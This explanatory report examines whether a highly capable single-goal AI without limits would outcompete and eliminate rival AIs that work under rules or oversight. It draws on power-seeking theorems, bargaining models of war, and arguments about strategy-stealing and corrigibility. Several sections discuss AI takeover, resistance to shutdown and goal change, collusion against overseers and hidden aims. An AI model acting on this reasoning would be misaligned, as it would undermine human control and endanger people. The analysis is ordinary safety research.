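# Would a highly capable AI with a single goal outcompete and eliminate rival AIs that work under limits?

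## The question, and the argument in steps

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect competition between highly capable AI systems to end with a single winner. They argue that an AI that pursues one goal, improves itself and accepts no limits would outgrow every AI that works under rules or human oversight, and would then eliminate them all. In their view, once the first such system exists, its rivals can do nothing to change the outcome. The argument combines two older ideas, a thought experiment about paperclips and a prediction about machines that design machines.

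In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Well-meaning programmers could produce such a machine by making a mistake in its goal system. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would harm people without malice, because they and their belongings are made of matter and take up space that the factories could use.

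The prediction about growth is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations omit but *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* restores. Even so, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

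Other AIs hardly appear in either text. Good compared his machine with people. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled", able to kill off all other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their interference, but he didn't take the point further. A claim about a contest between one AI without limits and others with them needs more support than these texts give.

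### Four properties that can come apart

The paperclip maximiser has one goal and no limits, improves itself, and is more capable than everyone else. Retellings usually present these properties together, but each can occur without the others.

The chess program Stockfish has a single goal. It never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy, and it changes its plans at once when a move blocks them, but it can do nothing outside chess. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, uses Stockfish as an example of relentless goal pursuit and adds that if such pursuit were enough to make an AI superintelligent, Stockfish would be a superintelligence.

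A machine can also lack limits without having a goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagined a system that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y". It may have no forbidden actions and no supervisor, but it also has no goal that would lead it to search for new methods or more power.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, illustrates a narrow kind of self-improvement. By playing against itself, it went in three days from no knowledge of Go to playing far better than any human. It stayed within the rules of the game and a training procedure that people had written. For superior capability, the counterexample is in Bostrom's own paper, which describes a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer, able to exchange only text with the outside world. He doubted that the fetters would last,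 because the machine might talk its handlers into releasing it, but until then it would be both superior and limited.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. People usually cite this "orthogonality thesis" as a warning that a brilliant machine could have an absurd goal, but it also implies that a machine with a fanatical goal may not be very capable. Having a single goal is therefore not enough to win. If the single-goal system does win, its advantage has to come from faster growth, freedom to do what others may not, or a head start.

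The goal also has to be open-ended, because a goal that expires soon or is easily satisfied gives an AI hardly any reason to fight over the future. Grace points out that a chess player who mainly wants to win the current timed game has no reason to stop and build up resources for playing better later. In this report, a *single-goal AI* is an AI whose choices all serve one open-ended goal, with no other value that could outweigh it.

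### What limits a rival may carry

A *limited system* works under at least one of four restraints, and an *unlimited* one works under none. The first is a ban on certain actions, such as breaking into other people's computers, however much the system would gain from them. The second is a requirement of human approval, under which the system can plan freely but must get a person's consent before it acts. The third is deference to correction, which researchers call *corrigibility* and which means that the system lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. The fourth is concern for others, which means that the system counts harm to people or other AIs as a reason against a plan.

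Requiring approval slows an AI at every decision, even if the person always agrees, while forbidding an action hinders it only when that action would be its best available move. Corrigibility conflicts with goal pursuit itself. Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y, since that would make X less likely to come about. MIRI extends this reasoning to shutdown, because an AI that is no longer running cannot work towards its goal. Developers therefore have to add corrigibility deliberately, since pursuing a goal does not produce it and gives the AI a reason to resist it.

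But an AI's single goal can be concern for others. Bostrom recommended a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness, and such a machine would have both a single goal and a limit. The argument about a single winner concerns an AI whose single goal does not include concern for others.

The *alignment tax* is the speed, ability or money that developers give up to make an AI do what they intend. A *rogue AI* acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and outside their control. An unlimited AI is not necessarily rogue, because its developers may have wanted it to be unlimited. Bostrom, for example, worried about developers who would build a superintelligence to serve only themselves.

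### The five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's paragraph as numbered premises, so that a critic could see exactly what denying the conclusion would require. The argument for a single winner allows the same treatment:

1. The single-goal AI has reason to remove its rivals.
2. Limits cost those rivals capability or speed.
3. The single-goal AI's lead over them grows.
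4. The lead becomes large enough to defeat all the rivals together.
5. Nobody stops the AI in time.

Each of the five premises can sound likely even if the argument as a whole is doubtful. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 90 per cent each, the result is about 59 per cent, and at 60 per cent each, it is about 8 per cent. This calculation covers only one route to a single winner. An AI might also win through luck or an enormous head start, even if limits slowed none of its rivals.

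The usual support for premise 1 is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. If the premise is false, an AI can be far ahead of everyone and still leave them alone, because its goal needs little or because trade uses fewer of its resources than war. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on what a winning lead would consist of, describes a case in which humans had such a lead and did not use it. In the early Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths. I think any such precedent offers little comfort, because a value other than winning held the United States back, and a single-goal AI by definition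 has no value that could outweigh its aim.

Without premise 2, there is no reason to expect the *unlimited* AI to win. The system that started earlier or had more computer chips would win, and that could as easily be a limited one. One way to defend this possibility is the *strategy-stealing assumption* that for any way an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers intend) gains influence, there is a counterpart that an equally strong human-directed group could use. Limits may even be an advantage. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, and that people have reason to avoid AI systems they cannot trust. An AI that everyone distrusts has fewer ways to earn money or gain access, at least while it depends on people's consent and cannot hide what it is.

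Premise 3 depends on the return on reinvested intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats as the key quantity in Good's argument. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months behind. If each 10 per cent gain in ability comes sooner than the one before, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's grows. If the gains arrive at a steady pace, the ratio stays the same, and if each takes longer than the last, it shrinks. In the last two cases the leader has to win with roughly the advantage it began with, or less. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but wrote that short of such changes, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional."

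Premise 4 requires a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The lead needed also depends on whether rivals combine. If strength simply adds up, an AI three times as strong as each of five equal rivals beats any one of them but is outmatched by all five together. The lead needed depends, too, on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one.

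Much stronger states have often failed to defeat weaker opponents. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, each of which failed against a far weaker opponent. These cases are weaker evidence about an unlimited AI than about a state, because Mateusz was asking whether the United States could impose its values without unacceptable moral harm, and an unlimited AI would not take such harm into account. Still, they show that control does not grow in fixed proportion to an advantage in resources. If premise 4 is false, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, in which neither side dares to strike first and both turn to proxy wars and displays of force.

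An AI can be attacked, shut down or deprived of its hardware until its lead is decisive, and premise 5 is that no one will do this in time. People who compare a runaway AI to cancer reject this premise, because bodies keep cancer in check even though cancer cells outgrow their neighbours. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the premise in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs smart enough to matter to collude instead of checking one another, and compare relying on such checks to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping them in warring factions. Collusion would remove a safeguard. But it fits less well with the rest of the argument, because AIs that can strike bargains against their overseers can presumably strike bargains with each other, and the single-goal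 AI then has less need to eliminate anyone.

### Four ways the contest can end

If the single-goal AI wins, it may have *destroyed* its rivals, so that no other capable AI is running, or *subdued* them, so that they still run but can't challenge it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described the milder version, in which the leader uses its technology to prevent others from catching up. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a usable test for this version, which is whether the leader is able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own.

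In both cases the world has become a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He also allows that a great variety of independent agents could live inside one. So even if competition among AIs were shown to end in a singleton, the losers might survive and the winner might have more than one goal.

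*Lasting coexistence* means that several AIs remain and none can overpower the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a fairly stable balance in which AIs compete and cooperate, perhaps while copying themselves into rapidly growing numbers. The armed standoff that Mateusz fears would also count as lasting coexistence. Coexistence among AIs does not guarantee that people will be safe. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises the possibility that AIs check and balance one another but act towards humans as one unchecked government.

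Finally, the single-goal AI may be *contained*. It exists, but people or other AIs confine it, switch it off or keep it too short of resources to matter.

These outcomes differ in how long they are likely to last. Destroyed rivals do not come back unless someone builds them again, and Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable for ever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Containment has to succeed every year. If it has a constant 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 34 years. That yearly chance could rise or fall, depending on whether the defenders improve faster than the system they are containing.

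## Why an AI with one goal might fight its rivals instead of sharing with them

A single-goal AI could have a reason to remove its rivals without being hostile to them. The argument starts from what almost any goal requires. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

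Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to further its goal. The robot has a strong reason to improve its own software and hardware, because a better algorithm improves every later game. But a bad change would last just as long, and if it altered the goal, every future version would work for something else. The robot therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to guard it. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off, and others can exploit such a person. The robot also tries to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. More space, time, energy and matter would help it too, as they help with almost any goal.

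Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means because they are useful. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent may also want some power without wanting enough to permanently disempower everyone else.

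Thorstad's argument is a good objection to the claim that capable AIs in general will try to dominate. It is much weaker against a single-goal AI, which has no scruples about taking what its rivals have and would consider only whether doing so serves its goal.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule of action that collects the highest possible discounted total. The power of a state is, roughly, what an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

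POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest total reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

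The theorems apply when, for example, turning right gives an agent a copy of every option that turning left would, under different names, and some extra ones. If the values of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, turning right is optimal for at least as many of the shuffles as turning left, under certain conditions on the layout of the environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. The player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, dying is best in two and staying alive is best in four.

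The original theorems assume that the agent is optimal and sees the complete state of its world. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and require only that changing the decision procedure's settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Even a procedure that chooses at random meets this condition, since it has no goal yet keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three. The results therefore come from counting outcomes, and they give every reshuffling of a goal equal weight, although developers choose goals on purpose.

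Thorstad uses this in a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same counting, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. Anyone who objects that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as little better than shutdown can no longer use counting to argue that shutdown is unattractive.

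The theorems don't include other agents. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. Gallow, using a different formal approach in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. This doesn't settle whether such an agent would fight a rival, because the rival and a war would both make the future less certain.

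The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected value. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. When many agents hold power and none can hope for either, the usefulness of power predicts much less about what an agent will do. An AI's motive to fight its rivals therefore depends partly on whether a decisive strategic advantage is within reach.

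### When fighting pays

Power over a shared outcome isn't always scarce. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. But agents that want different things and refuse to give way cannot all have such power.

An AI with a single goal has two reasons to fight another capable AI. The rival uses chips, energy and matter that could serve the goal, and it may be able to destroy the single-goal AI or rewrite its goal. A clever rival can be dangerous even if it owns almost nothing. Neither reason requires destroying the rival, because the single-goal AI could take its resources and leave it unable to act against it.

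Whether to attack depends on the odds. Set all resources at 1 and suppose the AI holds a share *s* in peace. If it goes to war, it wins with probability *w*, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of everything, and the winner takes what remains. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, expects *w*(1 − *d*) from war and should fight when this exceeds *s*. With *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, *w* must exceed 0.75. If value rises with the square root of resources, the AI compares *w*√0.8 with √0.6, and *w* must exceed about 0.87. The threshold changes a great deal with the goal:

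| How value depends on resources | A goal that fits | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | As many paperclips as possible | above 0.75 |
| Square root | Measuring something ever more precisely by repeating the measurement | above 0.87 |
| Square | As many links as possible between the machines in one network | above 0.56 |
| Full value at half of everything | Keeping one large factory running | never fights for more |
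| No value below 0.7 | One huge project that needs 70 per cent of everything | any chance at all |

The last two rows resemble Tarsney's distinction between "easy to please" and "hard to please" agents. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes close to ideal, so it mainly wants protection against the worst ones. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless, so it wants better odds of the few it prizes. Only the hard-to-please agent gambles readily, and an AI with a single goal can be either kind.

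In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) recounts Bostrom's argument that a limited target does not guarantee restraint. An AI told to make one million paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to recount them. But using spare resources is different from risking a war. If the AI is 99.9 per cent sure of success and defeat would undo its work, war can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 99.9 per cent.

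### Why a peaceful division can fail

The calculation so far assumes the AI's peaceful share is fixed, but the rival can offer more. Suppose the linear AI's chance of winning is 0.76. War is then worth about 0.61 to it, slightly more than its peaceful share of 0.6. To the rival, war is worth 0.24 × 0.8, or about 0.19. Any division that gives the AI between 0.61 and 0.81 is better for both than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such settlements exist under very broad conditions.

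Deals that both sides prefer to war exist even when the AI is certain to win. If war would destroy 0.2 of the resources at stake, the AI would end up with 0.8 by fighting, so it does better to accept 0.85 and let the rival keep 0.15. But the rival's share comes entirely out of what war would destroy, so the rival would have nothing to bargain with if the AI could win without destroying anything.

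Fearon traced wars between rational states to essentially two causes, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises as private information and commitment problems. Private information is a problem because states know their own strength and resolve better than their opponents do, and have reason to exaggerate them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts that this problem will be worse with AI, because its capabilities are hard to measure and its workings hard to interpret. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such failures to avoid conflict come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more intelligence may not help.

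A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two linear AIs divide the world's output each year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that output. The single-goal AI would win a war today with probability 0.7, but its rival is improving faster, and from next year the single-goal AI's probability of winning will be 0.2.

Both sides would do better under a lasting division of 0.6 to 0.4 than by fighting now. Over the ten years, the AI would receive 6 years' worth of output instead of 5.6 (10 × 0.7 × 0.8), and the rival would receive 4 instead of 2.4. But next year the rival could expect 0.64 from a war, so it would no longer accept 0.4, and the AI could keep at most 0.36. Even if the rival gave up all of the first year's output, the AI would get at most 4.24 (1 + 9 × 0.36). Because neither side can guarantee the lasting division they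 would both prefer, the AI does better to attack today.

Self-improvement could produce this kind of shift in power. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists rapid, discontinuous jumps in AI capability among the sources of commitment problems, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt transitions of power. An AI that expects to be overtaken has the strongest reason to attack early. An AI whose lead is growing has reason to wait for better odds, while its rivals have reason to strike before they fall further behind.

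Fear of attack can also lead to a fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI and a human authority that can each attack or hold back. If the AI's incentive to attack is negative, peace and mutual attack can both be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. Expecting an attack raises the AI's incentive, and once it reaches zero, conflict is the only equilibrium.

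### Binding agreements and merged goals

A promise that the rising side could not break would remove the commitment problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests, for two countries, that the rising one could promise not to become much stronger, or to compensate the other for its weaker bargaining position. AIs may be able to make such promises in ways that countries can't. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described how an AI could add to its own goals a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating also harms the AI, and then show the change to others as a deterrent. An AI could likewise add to its goals a promise to respect an agreed division. It would try to get round a barrier that someone else had imposed, but by Omohundro's reasoning it would protect a promise that was one of its own goals.

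This method gives the AI a second value that can outweigh its original aim, so it no longer has a single goal. The rival must also check that the change is real and that no unaltered copy is running elsewhere. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that such checks might be easy for AIs because they could read one another's source code and internal representations. That might make deception nearly impossible.

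Millidge also raised the possibility that AIs could merge, with a joint goal that gives more weight to the more powerful party. If each AI has only one goal, the result depends on how the joint goal combines them. Suppose a paperclip AI and a stapler AI merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one stapler. A successor that maximises the weighted sum will make only paperclips, so the stapler AI should refuse that merger, whereas one that maximises paperclips^0.6 × staplers^0.4 will divide the matter 60 to 40.

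The two AIs could instead draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance that the successor makes only paperclips. Linear AIs would value this exactly as much as the division. But the loser would have no reason to concede afterwards, which brings back the commitment problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this point about countries drawing lots for a holy site. A completed merger would also leave one decision-maker, though neither AI would have eliminated the other. Millidge, who called this part of his talk speculative, allowed that the world may always end up as a singleton.

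### Reasons to hold back

Gans argues that a paperclip AI might choose not to seek power at all. In his model, stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones without losing anything themselves, and the weak cannot form coalitions. An AI that can increase its power will do so as long as each increase brings in more resources than it uses. If that is true at every level of power, the AI ends up with all the resources.

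Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would seek resources for itself. The paperclip AI predicts that if it switched the specialist on, it would lose everything and make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off. It would have the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling the paperclip AI. It can still safely switch on research AIs, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them.

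Gans's result doesn't hold if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. Gans acknowledges this and leaves open whether an AI could do so, while Omohundro expects AIs to take great care to keep their goals as they improve. The paperclip AI's restraint is also risky within the model, because the strong may take what they like and a powerless AI keeps its resources only if nobody stronger wants them. Gans has identified a reason for an AI to hesitate until it can control its successors, and a more capable AI might reach that point sooner.

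A broader objection is that powerful creatures with different interests usually settle into indifference, avoidance or mutualism. People ignore plankton, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and look after bees, which pollinate their crops. Greater capability makes a rival easier to destroy, but it can also make the rival easier to trade with or avoid.

All three outcomes fit the earlier calculation. If trade raises the share the linear AI holds in peace from 0.6 to 0.7, its chance of winning must exceed 0.875, instead of 0.75, for fighting to leave it better off. If war would destroy 40 per cent of everything instead of 20, the AI gains nothing by fighting, even if it is sure to win. And an AI with no use for more resources has no reason to take them.

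These conditions may not last. Bees are safe as long as people have no cheaper pollinator. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) takes the view that mutualism fails when one side is far more capable than the other. This applies to weak AI rivals as much as to people, though not to rivals of nearly equal ability. An AI's indifference would not protect its rivals either. People have destroyed many rainforest species merely because they wanted the land, and a paperclip maximiser could use any land. Peaceful pairs of species are also weak evidence that AIs would share, because most of them do not compete for the same things, whereas two capable AIs may need the same chips and electricity.

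Millidge also argues that an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have fewer opportunities to trade than people do, because people want many different things at different times. A person can give up something that matters little to them in return for something that matters a lot, but the paperclip AI has no minor wishes to give up. The two AIs can still trade resources, such as spare electricity for spare chips, so that both produce more. That gives each a reason to keep the other running, at least until it can make what it gets from the other using fewer resources than it trades away.

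### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that earlier proposals gave an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and added deference to human correction as a constraint. Harms would remove the useful goal because it gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. He would train the AI only for corrigibility, which he says also means obeying its operators carefully and reporting problems, and the AI would have no moral values of its own.

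An AI built this way would have a single goal but still work under limits. Its relations with other AIs would depend largely on its operators, since its values would not stop it from fighting a war on their orders. Harms calls the approach extremely dangerous and would rather see capabilities research slow down. He also said that essentially no empirical work had followed his theoretical proposal, so it was still unknown whether training can produce such an AI.

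### The goals of current models

The reasons to fight apply to an existing model only if it has a stable, open-ended goal, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether any model does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking for optimal policies, for learned goals under particular assumptions about training, and in small simulated grid worlds. It concludes that whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question. Turner himself has warned against assuming that a trained agent pursues its reward. Reward changes a network during training, but the network may end up with an aim other than reward, or with none that is easy to describe.

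Small systems pick up unintended goals and carry them into new settings. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible, then cut down the forest in its new environment. These goals were stable enough to do damage, but they were narrow and the systems were very simple.

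Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he called far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the aims of saving lives and preventing suffering. The exchange suggests that telling a language model to have one goal does not turn it into a single-goal AI. The refusal is weak evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a model may not act as it says it would in a hypothetical case, and one that concealed its aims would have reason to give the same reply.

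Current models also lack some of what a long campaign would need. Tarsney wrote in June 2025 that language models were not particularly agentic on their own, although developers build them into systems that plan and act on a user's objective. Such an objective normally ends with the task. Harms observed in October 2025 that each running copy of a chatbot seemed like a new being that lacked the others' memories, but he could imagine a competitor whose memory spans all its users. He also argues that nearly every training run rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. If he is right, developers may be strengthening the drives Omohundro described without choosing an open-ended goal.

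## What limits cost a system, and whether it can copy an unlimited rival

Even an AI with every reason to fight its rivals has no special advantage over them unless their limits hold them back. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes the best-known case that limits need not hold them back. Suppose that people and the AIs working for them control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people with similar resources can match any strategy the AI uses and "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". People could then split into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources, and each group could do as well as the AI. Together they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future, or more if they combine to shut the AI down.

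The name comes from the mathematics of two-player games. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then use the same strategy. If the strategy later required the square already taken, any other move would do. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof requires that both players have the same moves and that an extra move never hurts. It fails for chess, where sometimes every available move makes a player's position worse.

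Christiano relied on a different result, by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, about games with many players whose shares always add up to 1. If 100 players have equal resources and options and all use the same strategy, each has an expected share of 0.01. If 99 of them are human groups, those groups can together expect 0.99. Taylor proved results like this only for restricted cases. One theorem covers a very specific type of game, and another requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies.

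Applied to people and an AI, the calculation needs seven assumptions:

1. The future is a fixed prize, so whatever one player loses, another gains.
2. Influence is proportional to resources, and people lose nothing by dividing theirs.
3. Every group has the same options as the AI, with the same consequences.
4. Every group chooses among those options as skilfully as the AI does.
5. People know that they have an opponent.
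6. The 99 groups want the same thing, so a gain for one counts as a gain for all.
7. Influence is flexible, so whatever the AI would acquire in order to make paperclips is also useful to people who want something else.

Equal skill is probably the hardest of these to arrange. People cannot beat a superintelligence unaided, so each group needs an AI that is as capable as the unaligned one and does what the group wants. If the unaligned AI stays hidden until it attacks, the 99 groups will also have no defence ready and no chance to make a surprise attack of their own.

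The result is also only an average. An expected share of 1 per cent could mean that the AI ends up with 1 per cent of everything, or that it has a 1 per cent chance of ending up with all of it. Even if every assumption holds, the contest could end in a singleton, though the AI would be no more likely to rule it than any other group of its size. An unlimited AI that starts with 60 per cent of resources can expect 60 per cent of the future, so the result offers little reassurance for a limited rival that starts late.

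### Strategies that a limited system cannot copy

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith added to them in a July 2025 talk. Some of these failures hurt the limited side once, while others hurt it at every step. Christiano allowed, for example, that an unaligned AI may care more about the distant future than people do. If the AI starts with 1 per cent of resources and people spend half of their 99 per cent on the present, the AI's share of the long-run future rises to about 2 per cent. A recurring disadvantage is much worse than a one-time loss like this. If the AI starts with the same share and its resources grow by 1 per cent relative to people's in every round of reinvestment, it catches up after about 460 rounds. At 10 per cent, it catches up after 49.

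The most obvious disadvantage for a limited system is that some actions are forbidden to it. A paperclip maximiser will lie, cheat and steal whenever that produces more paperclips, and a system that refuses has to find a substitute. It may be able to buy what the other would steal, but it then has less money for everything else. Sometimes no substitute exists, because the winning strategy brings about what the limited side wants to prevent. For example, people who oppose tyranny gain little by winning through tyranny. Carlsmith warns against assuming that tyrannical strategies always lose. Liberal societies have done well for about a hundred years, but that is a short time, and it tests only a few of very many political arrangements.

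People also need protection. An AI that no longer depends on them could spread a disease, ruin harvests or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and they could not retaliate the same way, because it does not eat or breathe. They would have to spend resources on shelters and medicine, while the AI could spend its own on growth. They are also vulnerable to threats against their lives and to persuasion.

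Carlsmith expects human workers to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but he argues that human values still need not lose, because AIs could do all the competitive work while human values direct it. He separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, the parents' concern for their children directs it, and the children don't have to be good at fighting. The guard is still at a disadvantage, though, because he has to stay near the children while an attacker with nobody to protect can go anywhere.

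Reflection takes time as well. An agent that never asks whether its plan is right can act sooner, even if the plan is a mistake by its own standards. People also have to agree on a plan. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Carlsmith adds that an agent saves effort if it doesn't mind its successors having different values. A single-goal AI can't save effort this way because, by Omohundro's reasoning, it has to check the goal of every successor at least as carefully as people would check the goals of their own successors.

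### Races that everyone would like to end, and locusts

Some competitions leave every participant worse off, and all of them would like to stop. Carlsmith's example is a race to settle the universe in which each side burns resources to arrive sooner. Suppose two equally fast AIs each reach half of the universe but burn 30 per cent of what they reach. Each ends up with 35 per cent of the total, instead of the 50 per cent it would have had if neither had burned anything. Arms races have the same structure. Both sides can avoid the loss if they make an agreement they can rely on, and Carlsmith has some hope that better technology will make such agreements easier.

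He thinks conflict with "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible, is harder to solve. Locusts might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. People would not copy that strategy, because they want to use the galaxy for something. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't copy it either, and would gladly sign a treaty against burning galaxies, but locusts would refuse because they like burning them.

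Fearon's argument about war depends on what fighting destroys, which helps explain why a treaty fails. In the earlier example, there was room for a settlement because war would destroy a fifth of all resources. If the AI with a 0.76 chance of winning is a locust that counts this destruction as a gain, it expects about 0.81 from war instead of 0.61. Its rival still expects about 0.19. These add up to 1, so no division of the resources can make both sides better off than fighting. This holds only if the locust values destruction no matter who causes it. A locust that valued only its own consumption could still lose something in a war, so it might accept peace in exchange for a reserve of galaxies to consume.

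Nobody knows whether burning resources wastefully would give a real advantage. Some people Carlsmith has talked to expect every side to reach the same maximum speed and settled galaxies to be easy to defend, but he is less confident. If they are wrong, the main remedy is to stop locusts from arising or to restrict how they compete, which could require a frightening amount of central control.

Locusts are also a problem for the argument about a single winner. Most single-goal AIs would not be locusts, because they want resources for some purpose. If the contest goes to whichever system spreads fastest, however much it wastes, a paperclip maximiser loses for the same reason people do.

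### Whether an AI can defer to people and still compete

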